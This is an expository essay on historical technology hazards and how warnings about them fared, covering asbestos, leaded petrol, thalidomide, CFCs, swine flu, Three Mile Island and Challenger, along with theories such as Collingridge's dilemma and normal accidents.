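
By this rule, the yearly risk 40 years after first exposure is about 128 times the risk after 10 years. A company doctor who followed new workers for 10 years would see almost none of the deaths their exposure would eventually cause.

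Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, studied insulation workers, whom factory studies had missed. An asbestos manufacturer refused him access to its records, so he used those of the workers' union. Of 392 men with at least 20 years of exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and lung cancer was seven times as common as normal. At the October 1964 conference where he presented these results, Turner Brothers' doctor suggested that the special dangers of the firm's regulated areas might have been completely eliminated. The doctor could have been sincere, because his claim concerned cleaner factories and workers with shorter exposure, but too little time had passed for him to know whether it was true.

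*The Lancet* argued in 1967 that banning asbestos everywhere would be ludicrous, because the material could save more lives than it endangered. The editors greatly underestimated the deaths. They also called asbestos "often irreplaceable", although some American oil refineries had used mineral wool instead since the 1940s. By the 1970s, substitutes existed for most uses, and fire safety could no longer justify most of the asbestos on sale. Asbestos was cheap partly because the people who fell ill, their families and the health service paid for much of the damage.

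A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims. Greenpeace had an interest in a high figure. But because asbestos diseases have a long latency, much of the harm in any such estimate comes from decisions made decades before the deaths.

Britain's ban took effect in 1999, and the European Union's covered all member states from 2005. Canada, then a major producer, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. Asbestos remains in existing buildings, so the EU also limits how much of it demolition and repair workers may breathe in. Since December 2025, member states have had to apply a limit of 10,000 fibres per cubic metre of air, 1/200 of Britain's 1969 limit.

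A US court overturned most of a ban on asbestos in 1991. In March 2024 the EPA banned white asbestos, the only kind still imported, but gave some chemical plants until the 2030s to stop using it. The agency said in 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, then dropped that plan within weeks. Some other countries have no ban. India's government had no proposal for one in 2022, according to *Analysis of the Indian Government's position on the use of asbestos*, and Russia and China still mine asbestos.

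### How long each warning waited

| Hazard | First credible warning | First documented harm | First effective control | Delay from warning to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radium paint, United States | 1924, Blum's report | 1924, the same report | About 1926, when lip-pointing mostly ended | 2 years |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922, Clark's letter | 1922, the poisoned workers in Clark's letter | About 1975, when unleaded petrol began to spread | 53 years |
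| Asbestos, Britain | 1898, Deane's report | 1898, the lung injuries she cited | 1980s, as limits tightened and use fell | More than 80 years |

The delay in the radium row depends heavily on which warning one counts. It is about 25 years if measured from the first radium burns, around 1901, but those burns gave little indication of the effects of swallowing a microgram of radium. Measuring the asbestos delay to the 1931 rules would shorten it to 33 years, but inspectors hardly enforced those rules.

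In all three cases, the first documented victims were workers, and this misled people about who else was in danger. Officials could treat lead as a problem for the factories that made the petrol additive while drivers were spreading it through cities, and asbestos as a problem for textile mills while builders were putting it into schools.

Radium was the easiest of the three to control. Only a few thousand people painted dials, the jaw disease was unusual enough for a dentist to notice, and the company could replace lip-pointing without giving up its product. The radium also stayed in the women's bones, where Martland could measure it years after they had left the factory. A man with lung cancer in 1955 might have breathed asbestos for 20 years, but if he also smoked, no test could show which had caused the cancer.

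## Dangers acted on early, and alarms that proved false

In the summer of 1942, three years before the first test of an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues meeting in Berkeley, California, that the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Petrol companies and asbestos makers had been able to wait and see who fell ill. But if Teller was right, nobody would survive to learn from the accident, so the physicists had to settle the question by calculation.

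Warnings that people heeded make a useful comparison with radium, lead and asbestos.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Air is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei can release energy if they fuse, but they repel each other, so they must collide at very high speed, which requires a very high temperature. Teller feared that a bomb could make the nitrogen in the surrounding air hot enough to fuse, and that the energy released would heat the next layer of air until its nitrogen fused too.

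According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took his calculations to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion. The answer depended on an energy balance:

the fire spreads only if energy gained from fusion per second > energy lost as radiation per second

Very hot air loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Cold air is nearly transparent to these rays, so most of the energy escapes without heating the air around it. Bethe concluded that the hot air would lose energy faster than it gained it.

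Teller and two colleagues wrote up a version of the argument in 1946. Where they did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, they assumed the worst. Even so, Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports, they found that more energy would be lost than gained at any temperature. The losses came closest to the gains above 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of an atomic bomb, and were still about 1.6 times as large. The hot region also had to be large enough to trap some of its own energy. By their figures, that meant heating a sphere of air 57 metres in radius, which would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The bomb tested in July 1945 had fissioned about one kilogram.

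Checking whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere took a few physicists some time, a trivial effort compared with building the bomb. It is harder to say how much the result should have reassured anyone. Arthur Compton, who supervised much of the early research, reportedly called ignition "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk it. In a 1959 interview, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had exceeded about three in a million. Hans Bethe later objected that there had never been any such chance.

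An energy balance gives a safety margin but does not directly give a probability. The remaining risk was that the physicists had overlooked something. Teller and his colleagues admitted this in 1946 and called for more work, because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Weapons scientists made that kind of mistake in 1954, when they expected about 6 megatons from a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific and got 15 because they had neglected a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The margin against igniting the air was far wider than that error, and other physicists confirmed the result in 1979. But in 1945 the people who had checked the bomb were also building it, and secrecy kept outsiders from examining their work.

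### Thalidomide in America and elsewhere

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It seemed unusually safe because rodents survived huge doses. In September 1960, the Merrell company applied to sell it in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the previous month.

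A 1938 law, passed after an untested liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, required American companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. Kelsey and her colleagues found that much of Merrell's evidence consisted of doctors' testimonials, and that the company knew little about how the body absorbed the drug. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, while Merrell complained to her superiors.

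In February 1961, Frances Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numb and tingling hands and feet after taking thalidomide for months. She wondered whether a drug that damaged an adult's nerves might also harm a fetus. During the war, she had helped show that fetal rabbits could not break down quinine as adult rabbits could. In May she asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, and the company had none.

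That November, the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to babies born with shortened or missing limbs, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug within two weeks. It had harmed at least 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States. Protection there was far from complete, because Merrell had been free to give doctors more than 2.5 million tablets as "investigational" samples.

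Kelsey asked for evidence that a careful company should have had, though she did not foresee the birth defects. The law let her keep the drug off the market until she received that evidence. Merrell had to supply the proof, the reverse of the Kehoe rule for leaded petrol. British doctors could read the same letter about nerve damage, but no British official had the power to demand safety tests before a drug went on sale. The drawback of Kelsey's caution was that Americans did without one more sedative for about 14 months.

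Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years trying to reform the drug industry, mainly because of its prices, and his bill was failing. In July 1962, the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story. That October, Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove through controlled studies that new drugs worked. The law also ended the automatic approval of drugs when regulators did not object, and it tightened the rules on experimental drugs. The requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

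The 1962 law also had drawbacks. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs reaching Americans had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and he argued that the law had harmed patients overall. The decline had started before 1962, so the law cannot account for all of it, and some of the missing drugs would have been useless. But his objection is serious, because nobody counts the patients who die because no company developed the drug they needed.

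### The pause on recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into the bacterium *E. coli*. In 1971, the cancer researcher Robert Pollack telephoned him to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so if the altered bacteria escaped, they might carry cancer genes from person to person. Nobody had evidence that this would happen, but Berg could not rule it out, and he postponed the experiment.

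In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes they did not naturally have for making toxins or resisting antibiotics. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

About 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Some of these were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. Others were biological, and required researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. These bacteria should die even if a technician's mistake let them out of a cabinet. The National Institutes of Health,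 which funded much of the research, issued rules along these lines in June 1976.

The pause lasted about eight months, though some scientists waited years for permission or for suitable laboratories. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. In tests published in 1979, government scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. Officials relaxed the rules in stages. The pause did not seriously harm the technology, since by 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria.

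No epidemic followed, but that alone does not show whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary. Better evidence came as the controls were gradually relaxed. Laboratories carried out enormous numbers of experiments without causing an outbreak, so ordinary gene-splicing is almost certainly much safer than Pollack feared. That conclusion does not cover experiments meant to make a virus more infectious. Critics complained that the scientists had chosen the agenda and left out biological weapons. But nobody could have known in 1974 how the experiments would turn out, and eight months was a short delay for finding out more safely.

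### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, who had discovered that lead stopped engines knocking, also directed the work that produced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison a family if they leaked. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, which Midgley demonstrated by inhaling some and breathing it out to extinguish a candle. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans and foam.

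Almost nothing near the ground destroys CFCs, so they accumulate. The British scientist James Lovelock detected them in the air over the Atlantic and wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what eventually happened to them. They published their answer in June 1974:

1. A CFC molecule drifts up over many years into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom.
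2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
4. The chlorine atom, free again, attacks another ozone molecule.

Chlorine from CFCs turns an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine survives, so a single atom can destroy something like 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs also last for decades or longer, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them.

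Molina and Rowland based their warning about CFCs on laboratory chemistry and calculations, without any measured loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a threat to health, much as Robert Kehoe had promised for leaded petrol. The United States nevertheless banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The ban cost little because manufacturers could use pumps or other propellants and many customers had already switched, but other uses of CFCs kept growing. The National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual ozone loss at about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979 and between 2% and 4% in 1984. A reasonable person could have concluded in 1984 that there was less cause for alarm.

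In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. No one had predicted this, because the calculations left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds. As with thalidomide, the first people to worry were right to, but the worst harm came in a way they had not foreseen.

In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet proved that chlorine caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements. It helped that DuPont, which was well placed to sell substitutes, had begun to support international limits in 1986, partly because it feared that the United States would impose stricter rules on its own. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the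 United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Later agreements ended almost all CFC production, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone to recover around 2066.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) treats CFCs as a case of late action because thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty. That was quick compared with the 53 years for leaded petrol. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, which made an agreement much easier to reach and enforce.

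### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Four warnings chosen because people were wise to act on them are no fairer a sample than a list of disasters. Critics of regulation have collected cases of the opposite kind, and Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, checked 88 of them. Hansen and Tickner explain that they looked first for the verdicts of international scientific panels, then for those of national agencies, and read the journals only when neither existed. Their test counts only risks that authorities regulated, and the "high confidence" it requires means at least 67%. Counting the entries in their published list gives these totals:

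| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The United States required warning labels on saccharin from 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, but the process that causes the cancer apparently does not matter in humans. In 1971, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize to prepare for the return of a blight, which turned out much weaker than expected. The FDA approved no new uses of food irradiation between the late 1960s and the 1980s, although later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. The fourth false alarm led to a vaccination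 campaign against swine flu.

Cox had a point about the "real" risks. The researchers counted the flavouring monosodium glutamate among them, for example, although food regulators consider it safe in normal amounts. But they were plainly right to include damage to the ozone layer, which a 1994 book had listed as a needless scare.

The number of false alarms depends more on the standard of proof than on any single case. In 1959, the American government warned that some cranberries carried traces of a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer. Allan Mazur counted this as a false alarm, according to Resources, whereas Hansen and Tickner considered the question unresolved. If researchers later cleared half of the 32 unresolved suspected hazards, and regulators had acted against all of them, the number of genuine false alarms would rise from four to 20.

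A false alarm can also do serious harm when regulators don't act on it. A 1998 paper on 12 children led many British parents to believe that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, caused autism. Large studies found no link, and health authorities kept recommending the vaccine, but fewer parents accepted it. In 2012 and 2013, more than a thousand people caught measles in an outbreak in Wales, many of them children whose parents had refused the vaccine during the scare.

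Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced", though they acknowledged that other researchers might classify the cases differently. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that critics of regulation often describe a real or unresolved danger as imaginary. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined 15 European laws and court decisions and found no clear rule for how much uncertainty justified acting, so people who agree on the science can still disagree about whether a regulation was excessive.

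Mazur looked for signs that would have helped people judge a warning when it first appeared. In his 31 cases, a warning was more likely to be true if it came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if it came from an official or a campaign group. It was also more likely to be true if it appeared on its own rather than among other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. Molina and Rowland's warning fits the first sign well, but Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in 1962, was writing as a journalist. Thirty-one cases are too few for a firm rule.

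### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed at least 40 million people. Every new strain known to doctors had caused a major epidemic, usually after appearing at a low level late in the previous season, as this one had. Officials had to choose between acting on incomplete evidence and waiting for more, the same choice people face with a technology that may be dangerous.

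Hansen and Tickner describe how one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, thought distribution would then take too long. His fear was reasonable, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, who developed mild symptoms or none. The researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely, but the programme went ahead.

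Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's makers, so Congress made the government liable. By December, about 40 million people had received the vaccine, and doctors noticed that recipients were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, more often than usual. The government stopped the programme that month. Swine flu did not return anywhere in the world that winter. Later studies put the vaccine's added risk of Guillain-Barré at about one in 100,000, or around 400 cases.

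The programme cost roughly $225 million, including lawsuits and compensation. The mild pandemic of 1968 had killed 33,000 people in the country and cost it $3.9 billion. In money alone, a vaccine that prevented all of that loss would have been worth buying if the chance of another such pandemic was above about 6%, or above about 12% if the vaccine prevented half of it. Many experts in March 1976 could reasonably have believed the chance was that high. Their mistake was to treat the decision as final. By the autumn, months had passed without a confirmed outbreak beyond Fort Dix, and officials could have kept the vaccine ready without injecting 40 million people.

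### Catalogues of technology panics

Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University built Techlashed, an online timeline of fears about technology. The Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* picks out nine of them: writing, the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games and the internet. It argues that every technology people expected to ruin society became an ordinary part of life, and that AI will probably do the same. Maynard's timeline is useful whether or not one accepts that conclusion.

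The list shows that people have often predicted the ruin of children, families or culture and been wrong about how bad things would get, so a new prediction of this kind deserves some suspicion. But the list leaves out radium, leaded petrol, asbestos, thalidomide and CFCs, and adding them would make the record much less one-sided.

Some of the nine fears were also partly justified. Kodak's cheap camera let strangers photograph people without asking. In 1890, two Boston lawyers cited such photographs when they argued for a legal right to privacy, and in 1903 New York banned using a person's picture in advertising without consent. People stopped worrying partly because lawmakers had dealt with some of the problem.

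Not every technology caused a panic. Jason Feifer, who hosted the podcast Pessimists Archive, planned an episode on why people had feared electricity. His guest Adam Allerhand, who had written a history of electric lighting, told him that people had not feared alternating current and had kept buying it. Another guest, the historian Jill Jonnes, suggested that electricity seemed like a better version of the light and power people already had. Their account is right about the market as a whole, but it overlooks the New Yorkers who cut wires off their roofs after John Feeks died. Those New Yorkers had seen good evidence of danger.

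Pessimists Archive's cartoon *Types of Moral Panic Papers* (2021) makes fun of researchers who ask whether novels corrupt children, conclude that they do not, and then ask the same about films and radio. It draws on the psychologist Amy Orben's account of a "Sisyphean cycle", named after the Greek king who had to keep pushing the same boulder uphill. Orben's own complaint was more about method, because researchers start again with each new technology and so usually find answers too late to help anyone decide what to do about it.

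Fears about morals also differ from fears about physical hazards because whether they came true depends partly on what people value. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Ongoing Series*, defines a moral panic as a belief that other people's behaviour or moral choices seriously threaten society. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates warns that writing will weaken memory. He may well have been right, since few people now learn long poems by heart, but most readers think the loss worthwhile. A fear of this kind can fade because people's standards change. Physical harm does not depend on people's attitudes in this way. Harrison Martland could measure radium in a dial painter's bones whatever he thought of her employer, and growing used to asbestos did not lower the rate at which people died of it.

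Many fears combine a moral judgement with a testable claim. The complaint that video games coarsen the young is mostly a moral judgement, but researchers can test whether the games make teenagers commit more assaults, and have mostly failed to confirm that they do. The bicycle's critics also made a physical claim when they warned in the 1890s that the strain of riding would leave women with a permanent "bicycle face", which anyone could check by looking at women who rode.

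## Why warnings fail: explanations since the 1970s

Lucy Deane warned about asbestos more than 80 years before Britain effectively controlled it, whereas the United States kept thalidomide off the market before anyone knew that it harmed babies. Since the late 1970s, scholars have tried to explain why warnings fare so differently. Most of them reasoned from a few technologies they knew well, so their explanations are worth testing on others.

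### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people seldom know what harm a technology will do while they can still easily change it. They can change it easily when it is new, but by the time they know about the harm, changing it has become "costly and slow".

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, a government could have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. By the time everyone could see it, seventy years later, people had arranged their homes and jobs around driving. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first, so changing it means changing them too.

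*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, describes other obstacles that Collingridge identified. Competing firms and countries concentrate on improving the technology they already have and stop exploring alternatives. A few experts can also dominate research on a hazard. This is known as the "Kehoe problem", after the physician whose laboratory set the accepted threshold for lead.

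Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to predict the effects of new technologies. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. For example, a town that expects to need more electricity can order one huge power station or add small generators every year. If demand stops growing, the town with small generators can stop buying them. But if the forecast is right, its power usually costs more than power from a large station.

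Croy objects that nobody can decide how much flexibility to preserve without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. He recommends that developers pursue at least some options that are easy to correct. His objection is sound, but people often know something useful about a danger before they can predict it in detail. A chemist can tell that a compound will last for decades without knowing what it will damage.

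The history of American cars supports the second half of the dilemma. When Cincinnati voted on speed governors in 1923, car dealers and motor clubs were strong enough to defeat the proposal. Few such opponents would have existed in 1908. But control was still possible after cars were entrenched, since Britain reduced its road deaths in 1935 with a speed limit.

Leaded petrol fits the dilemma badly. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, note that in 1925 many experts warned of its likely health effects. It had then been on sale for only two years, and alcohol could also prevent engine knock. Officials had a credible warning while control was still fairly cheap, but they let sales resume.

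### How exposure grows before harm appears

The dilemma is worst when harm takes a long time to appear. Suppose that exposure doubles every *d* years and that harm appears *L* years after exposure. By the time anyone sees the first harm:

growth in exposure = 2^(L/d)

Suppose that 100 people start work with a harmful dust in 1900, that the number starting each year doubles every five years, and that the disease takes 20 years to appear. The first workers fall ill in 1920. By then the number starting each year has doubled four times, to 1,600.

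If exposure has long been doubling every five years, only about one in sixteen of the people exposed so far started at least 20 years ago. For every worker who has already fallen ill, about 15 others will fall ill later, even if every factory closes immediately. The number of people starting work doubles again with every five years spent arguing about the cause.

Slower growth helps as much as earlier detection. If a disease takes 20 years to appear and the number of new workers doubles every ten years instead of every five, exposure grows only fourfold before the first illness. Exposure also grows fourfold if the number doubles every five years but doctors find a reliable sign of the disease after ten. Neither may be enough when latency is very long. Latency averaged 45 years among South Korea's asbestosis patients, and exposure that doubled every ten years would grow about 23-fold in that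 time.

Real exposure does not double forever, and people exposed on the same day fall ill at different times. The formula is still a useful check on the argument that a product must be safe because nobody has fallen ill. It gives a rough estimate of how many people may already have used the product by the time the first person falls ill.

### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

Some technologies do harm within minutes, and engineers still fail to prevent it. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that such accidents were bound to happen from time to time, however careful the staff.

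In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. There it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, to drive a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser controls the pressure in the core's water. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Perrow's account give this sequence:

1. At about 4 a.m., the main feedwater pumps stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but the core kept producing heat from radioactive decay.
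2. The backup feedwater could not reach the steam generators, because someone had left two valves closed after a routine test.
3. Pressure rose in the core's water, and a relief valve opened, as it should have. It then stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought that it had closed.
4. Water escaped through the valve as steam, and emergency pumps began to replace it.
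5. The water level in the pressuriser rose even though the core was losing water. No instrument showed the level in the core. The operators feared that the pressuriser would fill completely, which could damage the plant, so they reduced the emergency flow.
6. The main coolant pumps began to vibrate, and the operators turned them off. The water fell below the top of the core, which overheated.

According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and over a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes. Little radiation got out. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

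Perrow called this a "normal accident", meaning that it arose from how the system worked, not that such accidents were frequent. Small failures combined in ways the operators could not understand at the time, and their effects spread too fast for anyone to work them out. He called a system "tightly coupled" when trouble in one part quickly affects the others. This reactor's steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, while those of another design took at least 15.

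Perrow also thought that owners had a motive to describe accidents differently. If a company blames one bad valve, it can replace the valve and announce that the plant is safer. But the next accident may come from a different combination of parts, which is a good objection to the claim that accidents make technologies safe. Safety equipment can make matters worse by adding parts that interact. After the accident, the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, told operators to keep the emergency water running. Perrow reports that this proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the company moved back towards its old instructions.

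But Perrow went too far when he said that nobody could foresee such accidents. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also reduced the emergency water. They found the valve in time, and the reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer named Kelley investigated and wrote a memo urging the company to warn its other customers. Colleagues passed the question on to a manager named Karrasch, who eventually told one of them at a water cooler that it was okay, but the colleague could not tell which danger he meant. Nineteen months after Kelley's memo, the company still had not sent the warning.

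A presidential commission blamed a failure of communication. Karrasch said the memo had simply been a low priority, and Perrow agreed. Power companies sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events every year, and nobody had a good system for analysing them. That explains why people missed the warning, but the accident was still foreseeable, because Kelley had described the operators' most important mistake.

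The NRC says the changes it made afterwards, including better training and instruments, reduced the risk. As the regulator, it has an interest in saying so, but no American commercial reactor has melted since. *High reliability organizations* (2019) points out that Nancy Leveson, who studied boiler explosions, was also more confident than Perrow that engineers could manage such systems.

Steamboat boilers give Perrow's theory some support, because stopping the engine at a dock also stopped the pump that fed the boiler. But engineers later reduced the danger by fitting a separate pump. Asbestos fits his theory badly, because the dust killed people while factories were working as their owners intended, without any unexpected combination of failures.

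### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed.

The designers had expected the pressure of ignition to close the joint more tightly. In 1977, a test showed that it bent the joint open. The official report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traces what happened next:

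- In October 1977, the NASA engineer Leon Ray called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. A memo he drafted the following January warned of catastrophic failure.
- In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a seal. Nobody had expected the gas to touch it.
- In December 1982, NASA accepted that the second seal might not work as a backup. The following March, it waived its own rule requiring a backup.
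- In early 1984, after more damage, the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches. A seal had held in a laboratory test with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA kept flying, with a margin of about 5%.
- In October 1985, a Thiokol manager began a report on the slow work to fix the seals with the word "HELP!"
- On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system recorded the problem as closed, although nobody had fixed it.

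In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan recalls expecting to find "amoral, calculating managers". She instead concluded from the records that NASA's staff had mostly followed their procedures. She called what she found the normalisation of deviance, in which a group departs from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard.

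Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why the damage did not alarm people more. After a flight with damage, some later flights came back with less or none, so engineers thought they had solved the problem. When damage went beyond what they expected, they blamed unusual circumstances. Eventually such damage happened so often that it seemed routine. Schedules and budgets discouraged long investigations of problems the shuttle appeared to tolerate. Senior officials also relied on the project's own engineers for information, so extra layers of review mostly repeated the original judgement.

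The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this reasoning to surviving the first shot in Russian roulette, according to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*. Twenty-four safe flights are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be about 38% (0.96 to the 24th power).

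The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The commission estimated that the joint was at 31°F (−1°C) at launch. The managers had compared the temperatures of the seven flights with damaged joints, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. They had left out the undamaged flights, much as a historian might collect only the warnings that came true. With all 24 flights included, the pattern is clear:

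| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with signs of hot gas at these seals |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or warmer | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or colder | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Another possible cause was the higher air pressure that technicians used to test the joints from early 1984, which probably blew holes in the putty protecting the seals. All four cold flights came after that change, but so did 11 warmer ones, and gas had reached the seals on all four cold flights and only two of the warmer ones. The probability of a split that extreme by chance is about 1 in 90. The commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is. Still, the managers had good reason to wait for warmer weather.

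Vaughan's account fits NASA's managers better than engineers like Ray, who never accepted the damage as normal. It also fits the steamboat crews and inspectors who came to treat pressures above the legal limit as normal. It fits the US Radium Corporation badly, because its president was hiding the danger from officials rather than slowly growing used to it.

### Virilio's shipwreck

The French philosopher Paul Virilio made a broader claim than Perrow. In *Politics of the Very Worst*, a book-length interview first published in French in 1996, he said that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck, and whoever invents electricity also invents electrocution. He thought people should study accidents as part of their inventions, and he proposed a museum of accidents. He also feared that worldwide networks would make possible an accident that struck everywhere at once.

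Virilio's saying is a good reminder to ask, when designing a machine, how it will fail. It is a weak explanation because it doesn't cover how often accidents will happen or what would prevent them. Electricity did bring electrocution, as he said, but the American death rate from it eventually fell sharply while nearly everyone kept using electricity. Recombinant DNA fits his claim badly, since ordinary gene-splicing has not caused the epidemic that Robert Pollack feared. Virilio could answer that the epidemic may still come, but he could say the same of an accident from any technology, however safe.

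### Precaution or trial and error

People draw different remedies from these explanations. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency argued for more precaution. The 2001 volume ended with twelve lessons, including monitoring for long-term harm, comparing a product with its alternatives and keeping regulators independent of the industries they oversee. It also urged governments to act when there were reasonable grounds for concern and avoid "paralysis by analysis". The 2013 volume applied the argument to more cases, including leaded petrol.

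The thalidomide case supports the agency's advice to act early on incomplete evidence, because Frances Kelsey protected many children by asking for missing evidence before she knew what harm the drug did. The 1976 swine flu programme fits that advice less well. Officials acted early, but the vaccine injured people and the pandemic never came.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for the opposite approach in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He thought people who demanded proof of safety in advance wanted "trial without error", which was impossible because many dangers appear only in use. Refusing a new technology could also leave a worse one in place. A city that had banned electric light in 1880 would have kept its gas lamps, and nobody would have counted the people those lamps poisoned or burned as victims of the ban.

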